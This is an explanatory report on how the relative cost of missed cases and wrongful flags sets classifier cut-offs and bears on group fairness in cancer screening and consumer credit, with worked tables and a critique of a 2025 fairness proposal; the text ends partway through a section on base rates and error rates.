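# Missed cases, wrongful flags and fairness: what the relative cost of errors should decide in cancer screening and consumer credit

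## What mistakes can a classifier make, and how does their cost set the cut-off?

A binary classifier is a procedure that takes information about a person and returns one of two answers. In breast cancer screening, the information is a mammogram, and the answer determines whether the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. In consumer credit, it is an application and a repayment history, and the answer determines whether the lender refuses the loan. Many classifiers use a statistical model to estimate the person's risk, meaning the chance of cancer or future default, as a number between 0 and 1. They then flag anyone whose estimate is at or above a cut-off (or threshold).

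Models do not perfectly separate women with cancer from healthy women, or borrowers who will default from those who will repay, so they make mistakes in both directions. Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer healthy women and sound borrowers but misses more cancers and defaults, and lowering it does the reverse. Where to put it depends on how bad each mistake is, and a short calculation from decision theory converts that judgement into a number. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes using the same judgement to decide which mistake should be equally common in every demographic group. Using it to set the cut-off is older and better understood, and the fairness proposal makes little sense without that earlier use.

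### Four outcomes among 1,000 people

Suppose that 100 people in an invented population of 1,000 have the condition and that a classifier flags 200 people, 80 of them rightly.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 found cases | 120 wrongful flags | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 missed cases | 780 rightly cleared | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the population that has the condition, is 10%. The missed-case rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with the condition who are not flagged, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Medical papers usually report its complement, sensitivity, which is 80% here. The wrongful-flag rate, or false positive rate, is the share of people without the condition who are flagged, here 120 out of 900, or about 13%. Its complement is specificity.

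A person who has been flagged will want a different number, the share of flags that are correct. Here that is 80 out of 200, or 40%, but it changes with the base rate even if both error rates stay the same. If only 10 people in 1,000 had the condition, the classifier would find 8 of them and wrongly flag 132 others, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a cut-off. The classifier in the table is right about 860 people in 1,000, while a rule that flags nobody is right about 900 but finds no cancers. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that accuracy counts the two mistakes as having the same cost, which is true of few real decisions.

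### Which outcome counts as positive

In this report, a positive case is a person who has the condition the classifier looks for, meaning cancer in screening or future default in credit. This is the convention in medicine, but much of the credit literature counts repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the two errors.

| What the lender does | If default is positive | If repayment is positive |
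|---|---|---|
| Lends to someone who defaults | Missed case (false negative) | False positive |
| Refuses someone who would have repaid | Wrongful flag (false positive) | False negative |

The literature is inconsistent about which lending outcome counts as positive, sometimes within a single paper. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, first give "default on loan" as an example of a predicted outcome, but later give "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of the outcome coded as 1. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, code default as class 0 and avoid the terms "false positive" and "false negative" when developing their algorithm, because what those terms mean depends on the coding. A reader who meets a recommendation to equalise false negative rates in lending therefore has to check whether the false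 negatives are defaulters who got a loan or good borrowers who were refused one.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two fairness rules. Equalised odds requires the decision to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome, so for a yes-or-no decision, missed-case rates and wrongful-flag rates must both be equal across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker because it applies only to people with what they call the "advantaged" outcome. In credit, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, which means equal wrongful-flag rates. In screening, the matching requirement is equal missed-case rates, if one regards recall as the good outcome for a woman who has cancer.

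A classifier can satisfy both rules and still perform badly. A lender that refuses every applicant satisfies them, because in every group its wrongful-flag rate is 100% and its missed-case rate is zero. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat the rules as constraints and look for the complying classifier with the lowest expected cost, which depends on the cost of each type of error.

### From costs to a cut-off

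The derivation requires calibrated risk estimates, meaning that in every group, a share p of the people given a risk of p turn out to be positive cases. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for telling people apart, as in Flores and colleagues' example of a forecast that assigns everyone the same base rate.

Take a person with risk p. Let M be the cost of missing a positive case and F the cost of flagging someone wrongly. If the classifier leaves this person alone, harm follows only if the condition is present, so the expected cost is p × M. If it flags the person, harm follows only if the condition is absent, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Flagging is at least as good a choice whenever

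p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F.

Divide both sides by F and write R for the cost ratio M/F, the number of wrongful flags that would be as bad as one missed case:

p × R ≥ 1 − p.

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + R) ≥ 1, and so the rule is to flag when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + R).

The cut-off falls where the odds of having the condition are 1 to R, so the separate sizes of M and F don't matter. Someone who cannot put a figure on the harm of a missed cancer can still use the formula if they can say how many false alarms would do as much harm.

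The standard statement in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan began with a two-by-two matrix of costs, one for each outcome, and showed that all four affect the decision through a single number, the cut-off. The idea appeared earlier in medicine, where Flores and colleagues trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Medical students still learn it in much the same form. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, compares the cost of failing to treat a sick patient with the cost of treating a well one and derives the same fraction.

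A cost ratio of 0.1, where a wrongful flag is ten times worse than a miss, gives a cut-off of about 91%. Equal costs give 50%, a ratio of 10 gives about 9%, and a ratio of 49 gives 2%. To check that these cut-offs minimise total cost, suppose the 1,000 people fall into four bands of calibrated risk: 500 people at 1%, 300 at 5%, 100 at 20% and 100 at 60%. The bands contain 5, 15, 20 and 60 positive cases, 100 in all. The table gives the total cost of each possible rule, counting a wrongful flag as one unit.

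| Who gets a flag | Missed cases | Wrongful flags | Cost if R = 0.1 | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 10 | Cost if R = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,900 |
| Risk of 60% | 40 | 40 | 44 | 80 | 440 | 2,000 |
| Risk of 20% or more | 20 | 120 | 122 | 140 | 320 | 1,100 |
| Risk of 5% or more | 5 | 405 | 405.5 | 410 | 455 | 650 |
| Everybody | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

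The model and the people are the same in every column, so only the ratio changes which rule is best. At a ratio of 0.1, the best rule is to flag nobody, because no one's risk reaches 91%. At a ratio of 1, it is to flag only the riskiest hundred. At 10, it is the rule from the first table, with 20 missed cases and 120 wrongful flags, and at 49 it is to flag half the population.

A low cut-off means flagging people who are probably fine. In Elkan's example, a bank is rational to decline a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. With a ratio of 49, a clinic recalls a woman whose chance of cancer is 2%, even though the recall will be unnecessary for 49 out of 50 women like her. That 2% applies only to women right at the cut-off, and the average among everyone flagged is higher. In the table's second-to-last row, 95 of the 500 people flagged (19%) have the condition.

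The base rate does not appear in the formula, so a given cost ratio puts the cut-off at the same risk whether the condition is rare or common. The base rate does affect how many people have risks above the cut-off.

### What the formula takes for granted

Whether a cut-off suits the costs of errors depends mostly on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual risks. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing a good prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so measures of ranking do not change. But a man whose true risk is 40% is told it is 4%, declines a biopsy, and may have an aggressive cancer that goes undetected.

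Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on samples with far more sick people than the clinic will see. The resulting scores are too high until someone corrects them. Elkan derived a formula for the correction, which is valid if sick people and well people each look the same in the training sample as in the clinic and only their proportions differ. Suppose the training sample was half positive and the real base rate is 10%. The odds behind every score must then be divided by nine, so a score of 50% means a risk of 10%. If a clinic with a cost ratio of 10 applied its 9% cut-off to the uncorrected scores, it would flag people whose true risk was as low as about 1.1%, as though a missed case were 90 times worse than a false alarm.

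The same error can affect one group and not another. If a model states half the true risk for one group, a stated risk of 9% means a real risk of 18% for them, so a 9% cut-off that reflects a ratio of 10 for everyone else reflects a ratio of 4.5 for that group. For this reason, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on false positive rates as a measure of fairness, argues that using miscalibrated scores amounts to using the wrong cut-off. It argues that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure once people have settled on the right cut-off, but not sufficient, because a calibrated score can still be used with a badly chosen cut-off.

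The decision doesn't require perfect calibration, though. Flores and colleagues observe that a single cut-off requires only that each person's true risk fall on the same side of it as their score. A model can badly confuse 60% risks with 80% risks without changing any decision at a 9% cut-off. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, instead of correcting the scores, one can move the cut-off to the score at which the true risk equals the intended threshold, provided the calibration errors are known and the model ranks people correctly by risk.

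The formula also assumes that M and F each measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same kind of person. For a missed cancer, M is how much worse off the patient is than if the clinic had found it, so it depends on what treatment can do. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of those who take it a side effect as serious as a heart attack. A person otherwise bound for an attack gains 0.10 and loses 0.01, for a net gain of 0.09, while a person not bound for one loses 0.01. The ratio of M to F is therefore 9, and the cut-off is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, failing to treat would do more harm even though heart attacks were no worse, so the ratio would rise to 19 and the cut-off would fall to 5%.

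This kind of accounting easily goes wrong in lending. A widely used set of German credit records comes with a cost matrix in which lending to a defaulter costs 5, refusing a good customer costs 1, and both correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan objected that this is incoherent because a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal must be equal. The consistent version sets both to zero and records a repaid loan as a gain of 1.

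The objection matters when calculating a bank's profits, but it doesn't change the cut-off. In both versions, a wrongful refusal leaves the bank 1 worse off than the right decision would have, and a bad loan leaves it 5 worse off, so the ratio is 5 and the cut-off is about 17%. Counting the lost profit twice, once as a charge for refusing and once as a gain from lending, would raise the cost of a wrongful refusal to 2, lower the ratio to 2.5 and raise the cut-off to 29%.

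A single cut-off assumes a single cost ratio, but costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's cost matrix for credit card fraud, they depend on the size of the transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $100 purchase, missing a fraud therefore costs about 5.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal, and the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%. For a $1,000 purchase, the ratio is 25.5 and the cut-off falls below 4%.

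Patients differ too. The 2019 guide describes a younger patient with school-age children, who above all wants any lethal cancer found early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. *Decision curve analysis revisited* states that the ratio is typically subjective and will vary between clinicians and between patients.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the same cut-off is best for every group if the costs of errors are the same for everyone and the model is calibrated within each group. Everyone then faces the same standard, which Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see as a form of equity that earlier lists of fairness definitions had neglected. A shared cut-off does not guarantee that error rates will match across groups.

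### Reading a cost ratio off a cut-off

The formula also runs backwards. If t is a cut-off already in use, the cost ratio that would make it the best one is

R = (1 − t) / t.

A cut-off of 20% implies that a missed case is 4 times as bad as a wrongful flag. This implied ratio rises to 9 at a cut-off of 10%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. It rises steeply at low cut-offs, so moving from 2% to 1% roughly doubles it, to 99.

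Many doctors can say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer, though few could say how many times worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unneeded biopsy. A doctor who answers "no more than 10" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each useful one, which puts the ratio of the two harms at 9. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built their method on this idea, assuming that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment indicates how that patient weighs the two errors.

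An observer can also try to infer the ratio from behaviour. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when this succeeds. Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat for a heart attack. If the doctor minimises expected cost, the ratio can be calculated from the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. To find that risk, the observer needs to see decisions about patients who are close to it. The more such patients there are, the fewer decisions the observer needs to see. If every case is clear-cut, seeing more decisions doesn't help, because any cut-off between the two extremes fits what the doctor does. The same problem arises, less severely, in the population of 1,000. A clinic that flags the people at 20% and spares those at 5% could have a cut-off anywhere in between, so the implied ratio could be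 anywhere from 4 to 19.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can sometimes recover the ratio from a doctor's decisions, even if they are imperfect because, for instance, the doctor ignores part of the record, as long as the doctor decides as well as possible within that limitation. Recovering the ratio is harder and needs further assumptions when the observer does not know what the doctor ignores.

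When applied to real decisions, the method can reveal ratios that nobody chose. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, calculated what he called benefits–harms ratios for 28 emergency physicians from a published study of trauma triage. The middle 90% of the distribution ran from 16 to 45. A ratio of 16 means acting at a risk of about 6%, and a ratio of 45 means acting at about 2%, so the cut-off applied to a patient depended on which physician was on shift. Herzog says decision makers are often unaware of their ratios, and he suggests showing physicians theirs.

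An implied ratio gives the relative costs that would justify a cut-off, but people also choose cut-offs for other reasons. A hospital with 50 biopsy slots a week may flag the 50 riskiest patients, so its cut-off is the risk of the fiftieth patient and reflects its staffing. Pfohl and colleagues explicitly exclude such resource limits from their analysis.

Lenders can also choose a cut-off by capping one of the error rates. The bank sets the highest missed-case rate it will tolerate, then makes the wrongful-flag rate as low as it can. Fan and colleagues recommend this approach because error costs are hard to specify and there are no standards for them, and they report that several loan companies already use it. When the population is fully known, each cap corresponds to one cost ratio, but the cap alone isn't enough to identify that ratio. A bank could keep the same cap for years while changes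 in its applicants shifted the implied ratio considerably.

### Net benefit

A cost ratio can also settle whether a test is worth using at all. The measure for this, net benefit, comes from the same 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin, who first applied it to models predicting the spread of prostate cancer to the seminal vesicles. It counts the true positives, subtracts the wrongful flags after weighting them by the odds of the cut-off, and divides by the number of people assessed:

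net benefit = (true positives − wrongful flags × t / (1 − t)) / people assessed.

Since t / (1 − t) equals 1/R, each wrongful flag cancels one R-th of a found case.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen, a blood marker, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Current practice is to biopsy all 100, which finds the 25 cancers but involves 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new marker would send only 72 men to biopsy, finding 22 cancers with 50 unnecessary biopsies. A urologist willing to do 10 biopsies to find one cancer accepts 9 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, a ratio of 9. At that ratio, biopsying everyone scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 and using the marker scores 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so switching to the marker would do slightly more harm than good.

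Net benefit is measured in found cases, so a score of 16.4 is as good as finding 16.4 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The marker misses three cancers to avoid 25 unneeded biopsies, so it is worth using only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. That corresponds to a cut-off of roughly 11%. A doctor who would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer should ignore the marker (net benefit is 19.4 with it and 21.1 without), while one who wants a 20% risk before doing a biopsy should use it (9.5 with it and 6.25 without). The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are the same for both doctors, so those figures alone cannot determine whether either should use it. Because the right ratio of harms is open to dispute, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of cut-offs, which gives a decision curve.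 A model with the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range is worth using whichever ratio in that range is right.

A rule has a higher net benefit than flagging nobody exactly when the share of its flags that are right exceeds the cut-off, as *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains at length. In the first table, 40% of flags are right, far above the 9% cut-off for a ratio of 10, and the net benefit is (80 − 120/10) / 1,000, or 6.8%. But net benefit is calculated over the whole population, so it would be 6.8% whether the 20 missed cases fell evenly on two groups or all on one.

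## Why might the costlier mistake be the one to equalise between groups?

Clinics and lenders can rarely equalise both error rates between groups without making trade-offs they won't accept, so they have to decide which gap to close. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung base this choice on the relative harm of the two errors.

They start from what they call the canonical approach to group fairness. The designer assigns a loss α to false negatives and a loss β to false positives, then adds up the groups' loss-weighted error rates in proportion to group size. The best classifier has the smallest total among those with the same false negative rate in every group. The ratio α/β serves as the cost ratio.

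For cancer, they put this ratio far above 10. They argue that a missed cancer delays treatment, while a doctor can send a wrongly flagged patient for the next test without mentioning the suspicion. For credit cards, they put it far below 0.1, because they think refusing people who deserve credit does more social harm than lending to people who may not repay, especially when the refused households are poor. If a clinic applied the cancer ratio literally, it would recall even women whose risk is well below 9%. A lender applying the credit ratio would refuse only applicants whose chance of default is above 91%. Whether the evidence supports either ratio is a separate question.

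Exact equality may be unattainable, so Wu, Blume and Yeung allow the false negative rates of any two groups to differ by at most τ, for which they suggest 5 percentage points. They treat the relative cost of errors as clear in cancer and credit, but find it hard to settle in criminal justice, their main subject. Failing to prosecute a dangerous suspect puts the public at risk, while prosecuting too many people wastes resources and stigmatises communities.

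### The missing premise

The paper goes from the costs of errors to a fairness constraint without spelling out the argument. One way to rebuild it is this:

1. In a given use, one error does more harm than the other.
2. A designer usually has to leave a gap between groups in at least one error rate.
3. Of two gaps of the same size, the gap in the more harmful error is the worse unfairness.
4. So a designer who can close only one gap should close the gap in the more harmful error.
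5. Missing a cancer is worse than an unneeded recall, and refusing a sound borrower is worse than lending to a defaulter. So clinics should equalise missed-case rates, and lenders should equalise wrongful-flag rates.

Wu, Blume and Yeung leave out the third premise, which turns a judgement about harm into one about fairness. Someone could accept the first judgement and reject the second. They might think, for instance, that a clinic wrongs people by making more mistakes about their group, however serious those mistakes are.

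The best argument for equalising the costlier mistake is that a gap in its rate harms people in the worse-off group more than an equal gap in the other mistake would. Suppose a missed cancer does 10 units of harm and a wrongful flag does 1, and a clinic misses 20% of cancers in one group and 25% in another. A woman with cancer in the second group is 5 percentage points more likely to have it missed, so her expected loss from belonging to that group is 0.5 units. If the 5-point gap were in wrongful flags instead, a healthy woman in the worse-off group would expect to lose only 0.05 units. If unfairness depends on how much worse off people are because of their group, the gap in missed cancers is ten times as unfair.

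A more formal version follows from the method that Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, developed for auditing classifiers. They give a gap between groups its own cost to society, on top of the costs of the individual errors. They then accept a gap only up to a multiple, λ, of the difference in average true risk between the groups. For wrongful flags,

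λ = (M + F) / cost of a wrongful-flag gap,

where M and F are the costs of one missed case and one wrongful flag. The formula for missed cases has the cost of a missed-case gap on the bottom. Now suppose that a gap in either error costs k times as much as a single error of that kind. The two multiples become (1 + R)/k for wrongful flags and (1 + 1/R)/k for missed cases. The first is exactly R times the second, so at a cost ratio of 10, the same difference in risk would excuse a wrongful-flag gap ten times as large as the missed-case gap it would excuse.

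That expresses the missing premise in numbers, but it depends on k being the same for both errors. Menghani and colleagues don't assume this, and propose asking policymakers about each kind of gap separately. Their method also limits both gaps, whereas the rule in the 2025 paper would limit only one.

The comparison between two women also leaves out how many people each gap affects. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, a 5-point gap in missed-case rates means 5 more missed cases, or 50 units of harm if a missed case is 10 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. A 5-point gap in wrongful-flag rates means 45 more wrongful flags, or 45 units. If the base rate is 1%, the missed-case gap accounts for 5 units of harm and the wrongful-flag gap for 49.5.

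If the gaps between groups in missed-case and wrongful-flag rates are the same size, the missed-case gap does more total harm to the group only if the cost ratio is greater than the odds against having the condition. Those odds are 9 to 1 at a base rate of 10% and 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1%. Screening programmes look for rare conditions, so the error that is worse for one patient can easily do less total harm to the group. The premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about what a clinic owes each woman with cancer than as a claim about the total harm to her group.

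### Help, harm and the fairness tree

Rules of this kind are older than the 2025 paper. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit for comparing a model's errors across groups. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it before its release complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them. In response, the team worked with policymakers on a flow chart called the "fairness tree".

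The decision tree's central fork is about what happens to the people the model flags. The user should compare wrongful flags across groups if the action could hurt those people, as with a housing inspection that may end in a fine, and missed cases if it helps them, as with housing assistance. The type of action is a rough substitute for a cost ratio, which the tree does not include. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which recommends the tree to people who build models for the city, explains that distinguishing punitive from assistive actions helps identify the most harmful errors.

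Before users of the tree reach the question of help or harm, they decide whether they want groups to have equal shares of the selections or equal errors, and whether they trust the recorded outcomes. Afterwards they choose a denominator. Wrongful flags can be measured as a share of the whole group, of everyone flagged, or of the people who should not have been flagged. Only the last is the wrongful-flag rate, so knowing which error is worse is not enough to determine what to equalise.

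One of Saleiro and colleagues' audits shows how much the denominator matters. A large American city had 150 places in a programme of preventive help for people likely to reoffend within six months, and about 400,000 people to choose from. The team compared only misses, reasoning that extra help would not hurt anyone who didn't need it. But about 17,600 people in the pool (4.4%) would reoffend, and the model would find only about 110 of them. Its missed-case rate was therefore above 99%, and the team judged that comparing such rates made little sense.

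They instead compared the share of unselected people who went on to reoffend, found 5.6% among African Americans and 3.5% among white people, and counted the difference as a bias in the model. Yet choosing 150 people out of 400,000 hardly changes the make-up of the rest, so both figures are close to the groups' base rates. Any other way of choosing the 150 would have produced nearly the same gap.

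Many actions also help some of the people flagged and hurt others. A recall, for example, helps a woman who has cancer and harms a healthy one. The tree's two-way fork can't represent both effects, but a cost ratio can, which is one advantage of the 2025 proposal.

Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, come closest to stating the rule in terms of costs. They write that equal false negative rates ensure fairness when false negatives cost society much more than false positives, and they name loans and hiring as suitable uses. Their positive cases are the deserving applicants, so in lending they mean equal rates of wrongful refusal. They don't argue for the step from cost to fairness either. They add that equalised odds may be too strict where the two errors cost society about the same. This is hard to reconcile with the missing premise, that a gap between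 groups is worse when it is in the costlier error. On that premise, when the costs are equal, a designer has as much reason to close one gap as the other.

### Two faults in the formula

The proposal's formula does not match its examples. In the credit example, Wu, Blume and Yeung set the ratio of false negative to false positive costs far below 0.1 because they consider lending to a defaulter the lesser harm. The false negative must then be the loan to the defaulter. But the optimisation problem they give for this case minimises false negatives and equalises false negative rates, even though they consider a false negative less than a tenth as bad as a false positive.

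Later in the paper they discuss the "false negative rejection rate" of African American applicants, meaning wrongful refusals. "False negative" now refers to the other error, but the ratio has not changed. A hypothetical lender with two groups of 1,000 applicants shows the consequence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, granted a loan | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
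| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, refused | 90 (10%) | 270 (30%) |

When default is counted as the positive outcome, this lender satisfies the constraint exactly. But a creditworthy applicant in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, which is the inequality that Wu, Blume and Yeung set out to prevent.

The lender can fix this in either of two ways. It can keep default as the positive outcome, leave the ratio below 0.1 and equalise false positive rates, or it can count repayment as positive, invert the ratio so that it is above 10 and equalise false negative rates. The fairness tree is less prone to this mistake because its users start with how the decision affects people. If the model flags applicants for refusal, the action is punitive and the user looks at false positives. If it picks applicants to receive loans, the action is assistive and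 the user looks at false negatives. In both cases, the errors are creditworthy people whom the lender turned away.

The second fault is in the final version of the objective, which contains only false negatives:

minimise the sum over groups of α × false negative rate × group's share of the population,

provided that no two groups' false negative rates differ by more than τ. A clinic can solve this without looking at a single mammogram. If it recalls every woman, it misses no cancers, so the sum is zero and so is every gap. No classifier can do better, whatever the values of α and τ. In the population of 1,000 used earlier, this "perfect" solution recalls 900 healthy women. For a lender the perfect solution is to refuse everybody, or, if false negatives are wrongful refusals, to lend to everybody.

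Dropping the false positives also removes the cost ratio from the calculation. Without β, α multiplies the whole sum, so doubling it doubles every classifier's score and leaves their order unchanged. Yet Wu, Blume and Yeung present the choice of error costs as an ethical decision that their method makes explicit. They also name greater accuracy, defined as a weighted sum of both errors, as a benefit of relaxing exact equality. A looser constraint does allow a more accurate classifier, but the designer has no reason to pick it when the objective leaves out false positives.

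### Keeping both errors in the calculation

The simplest fix is to count the wrongful flags again. In the earlier population with four bands of risk, flagging everyone then has the lowest total cost only when a missed case is at least 99 times as costly as a wrongful flag, because only then is it worth flagging even people with a 1% risk.

The designer should also count errors rather than add up error rates, which is what the paper's formula does. With 100 positive cases in 1,000 people, one more missed case raises the missed-case rate by one percentage point, but one more wrongful flag raises the wrongful-flag rate by only a ninth of a point. Weights of 10 and 1 on the two rates therefore treat a missed case as 90 times as bad as a wrongful flag. In a group with a base rate of 5%, the same weights treat it as 190 times as bad. Two women at the same risk could then get different decisions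 because their groups had different base rates, even before anyone imposed a fairness constraint.

Designers who cannot put a figure on the harm from each kind of error can cap one error rate and minimise the other, as some loan companies do. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to price exactly, and that clinical practice instead fixes one kind of accuracy and maximises the other. A clinic might require a test to find at least 95% of cancers and then choose the version that wrongly flags the fewest healthy women. Recalling everyone would also meet that requirement, but it would wrongly flag every healthy woman.

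A classifier that meets a cap on missed cases in the data used to build it may exceed the cap in new data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers that found exactly 95% of positive cases in the original data found fewer than 95%, on average, in new data. The fitting procedure picks the combination of test results that does best in the sample, and part of that success is luck. Huang corrects for this by repeatedly splitting the data in half, fitting the classifier on one half and checking it on the other, then shifting the cut-off by the estimated shortfall.

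The shortfall matters for fairness because it depends on sample size. In Huang's theory, it is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the sample size. If a clinic fitted separate classifiers to two otherwise similar groups, one an eighth the size of the other, the shortfall would be about four times as large in the smaller group. Although both groups would have the same 95% target, the clinic would miss a larger share of cancers in the smaller one.

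Fan and colleagues add a fairness limit to the Neyman-Pearson approach. Their lender caps both the share of defaulters who get loans and the gap between groups in wrongful refusals, then refuses as few creditworthy applicants as possible within those limits. The fairness limit applies to the error that Wu, Blume and Yeung meant to equalise, and the lender no longer has a reason to refuse everyone.

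They illustrate it with two equally large groups whose credit scores follow bell curves. In both groups defaulters average 0 and repayers average 4, but the scores are three times as spread out in group B, so they predict repayment less accurately there. The table compares three rules, with the figures for each group calculated from those curves.

| Rule | Defaulters given loans | Creditworthy refused, group A | Creditworthy refused, group B | Creditworthy refused, both groups | Gap |
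|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors in total | 13.8% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 13.8% | 23.0 points |
| Cap of 10% on loans to defaulters | 10.0% | 7.5% | 31.6% | 19.5% | 24.1 points |
| Same cap, and gap of at most 10 points | 10.0% | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% | 10.0 points |

The last rule narrows the gap, but almost entirely by refusing a larger share of the creditworthy people in group A. Their refusal rate nearly triples, while the rate in group B falls by less than half a percentage point. The lender could have helped group B more by lowering its cut-off, but it had already reached the cap on loans to defaulters. The limit on the gap also doesn't restrain the other error, and under the last rule the lender accepts about 20% of the defaulters in group B and fewer than 0.1% of those in group A.

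### How many errors, and who bears them

The table separates two decisions that the 2025 proposal combines. One is how many errors of each kind to accept overall. Moving from the first rule to the second reduces loans to defaulters and increases wrongful refusals, but hardly changes the gap between groups. The other is how to divide those errors between groups. Moving from the second rule to the third keeps loans to defaulters at 10% and cuts the gap by more than half, but increases wrongful refusals.

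A cost ratio answers the first question because it gives the weight of one kind of error relative to the other, whoever suffers them. Two people who both use a ratio of 10 can still disagree about how much it matters whether 20 missed cancers fall evenly on two groups or all on one. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, different parties can make the two decisions. The bank chooses its cap on loans to defaulters, and regulation or social norms determine the permitted gap between groups.

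How large that gap may be is a choice, and so is how to measure it. Günlük and Lawless minimise the classifier's errors while keeping the largest difference between any two groups within a set limit. Saleiro and colleagues compare ratios instead. Under the "80% rule", one of the settings in their toolkit, each group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a reference group. Missed-case rates of 1% and 6% satisfy a limit of 5 percentage points but fail the 80% rule, because patients in one group are six times as likely to have their cancer missed. Rates of 50% and 60% satisfy the 80% rule but exceed the 5-point limit.

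Wu, Blume and Yeung see a further problem with their limit, which caps the size of the gap but allows it in either direction. A bank that already wrongly refuses Black applicants more often than white ones could continue to do so under a tolerance of 5 points. Requiring a wrongful refusal rate 5 points lower for Black applicants would be affirmative action by race, which they expect to cause legal controversy.

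A designer could also use the cost ratio to decide how errors are distributed, by requiring their total cost to be equal in each group. Menghani and colleagues object to a criterion of this kind, proposed by Pleiss and colleagues in 2017, because it could treat a system as fair even if one group gets all the false positives and the other all the false negatives. For example, if one missed cancer counts as much as 10 wrongful recalls, a clinic that missed 20 cancers in one group and wrongly recalled 200 healthy women in another would impose a cost of 200 units on each group.

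They suggest asking policymakers directly how much they mind a gap. Suppose one system wrongly flags 30% of group A and 10% of group B, an average of 20%, while another wrongly flags the same share of both. The policymaker is asked how high that shared rate would have to be before they preferred the unequal system. A policymaker who says 20% gives the gap no weight. By their formula, one who says 25% gives the gap the same weight as a wrongful flag, and one who says 21% gives it a fifth of that weight. If the average true risk of people without the condition is one percentage point higher in group A, the policymaker who said 25% would accept a gap of up to 5 points in wrongful-flag rates and the one who said 21% would accept up to 25 points, even if both thought a missed case was four times as bad as a wrongful flag.

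## Does one cost ratio for everyone conflict with equal error rates?

A clinic that applies the same cost ratio to every patient will also use the same cut-off for everyone. If the condition is more common in one group than in another, that cut-off usually gives the groups different error rates. To equalise either rate, the clinic has to move at least one group's cut-off, which implies a different cost ratio for that group. Wu, Blume and Yeung use the cost ratio to choose which error rate to equalise, but a clinic that follows their advice exactly will usually end up applying different ratios to different groups.

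### Why different base rates lead to different error rates

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) links the two error rates to the base rate, p, and to precision, the share of flags that are right:

wrongful-flag rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − missed-case rate).

The identity follows from counting. Among N people, the classifier finds pN × (1 − missed-case rate) cases. For each case found, it makes (1 − precision) / precision wrongful flags. Dividing the total number of wrongful flags by the (1 − p)N people without the condition gives the wrongful-flag rate.

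Suppose that precision is 40% and the missed-case rate is 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 10% and 20%.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Cases found | 80 | 160 |
| Flags, if 40% are right | 200 | 400 |
| Wrongful flags | 120 | 240 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 13% | 30% |

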